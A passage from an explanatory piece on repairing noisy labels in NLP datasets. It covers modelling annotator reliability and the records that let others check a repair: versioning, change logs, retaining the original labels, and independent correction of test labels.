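Labels from an unreliable annotator then have little influence. On three datasets with real crowd labels, this method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. However, the researchers had picked the most and least reliable annotators for these datasets, which makes reliability easier to learn. On a fourth dataset, whose annotators were about equally reliable, the method made no difference.

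Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated annotators who made the same mistake every time. With one good annotator and two bad ones, their method beat ordinary fine-tuning of the largest model they tested by 4.8 points when the errors were consistent and by 17.3 when they were random. An auditor could treat each template as an annotator, but a template usually covers its own kind of question, so the model would have difficulty distinguishing an unreliable template from a difficult subject.

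### Records that let others check a repair

Other people need to be able to check that the repaired labels are better than the originals, and four kinds of record let them do so.

**Versions.** Each release needs its own number and should never change afterwards. lexEN comes with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and any later correction will become a new version. Scores are hard to interpret without knowing which version of the labels was used. One set of GPT-5.5's answers to the same 4,861 items scores 85.4% against the original labels, 91.8% against the linguist's and 95.6% against lexEN.

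The record of each change should give the old label, the new one, who or what made the change, and why. A reason such as "multiplier for men corrected in the script" explains 1,000 changes at once and lets a reader search for exceptions. For the relabelled SemCor, Philippov and colleagues publish the candidate senses, the one chosen, the model and a code identifying the prompt. For lexEN, they also publish each lexicographer's choices and comments, including those on removed items.

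After a dataset is corrected, the original labels should stay available under the same example numbers, so that anyone can train a model on each set and compare the two, or undo a change that turns out to be wrong. Sirichotedumrong and colleagues released both the original and the corrected Thai labels partly for this reason, and both relabelled versions of SemCor keep the original label beside the new one.

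The people who correct the test labels should work from the source material, without the repaired script or the model that relabelled the training data. They should finish before anyone sees the retrained model's results, and review some random items as well as suspicious ones. If the budget covers only a few hundred test items, having experts answer those independently is better than running the training repair on the whole test set, because the test would then score the repair's mistakes as correct answers.
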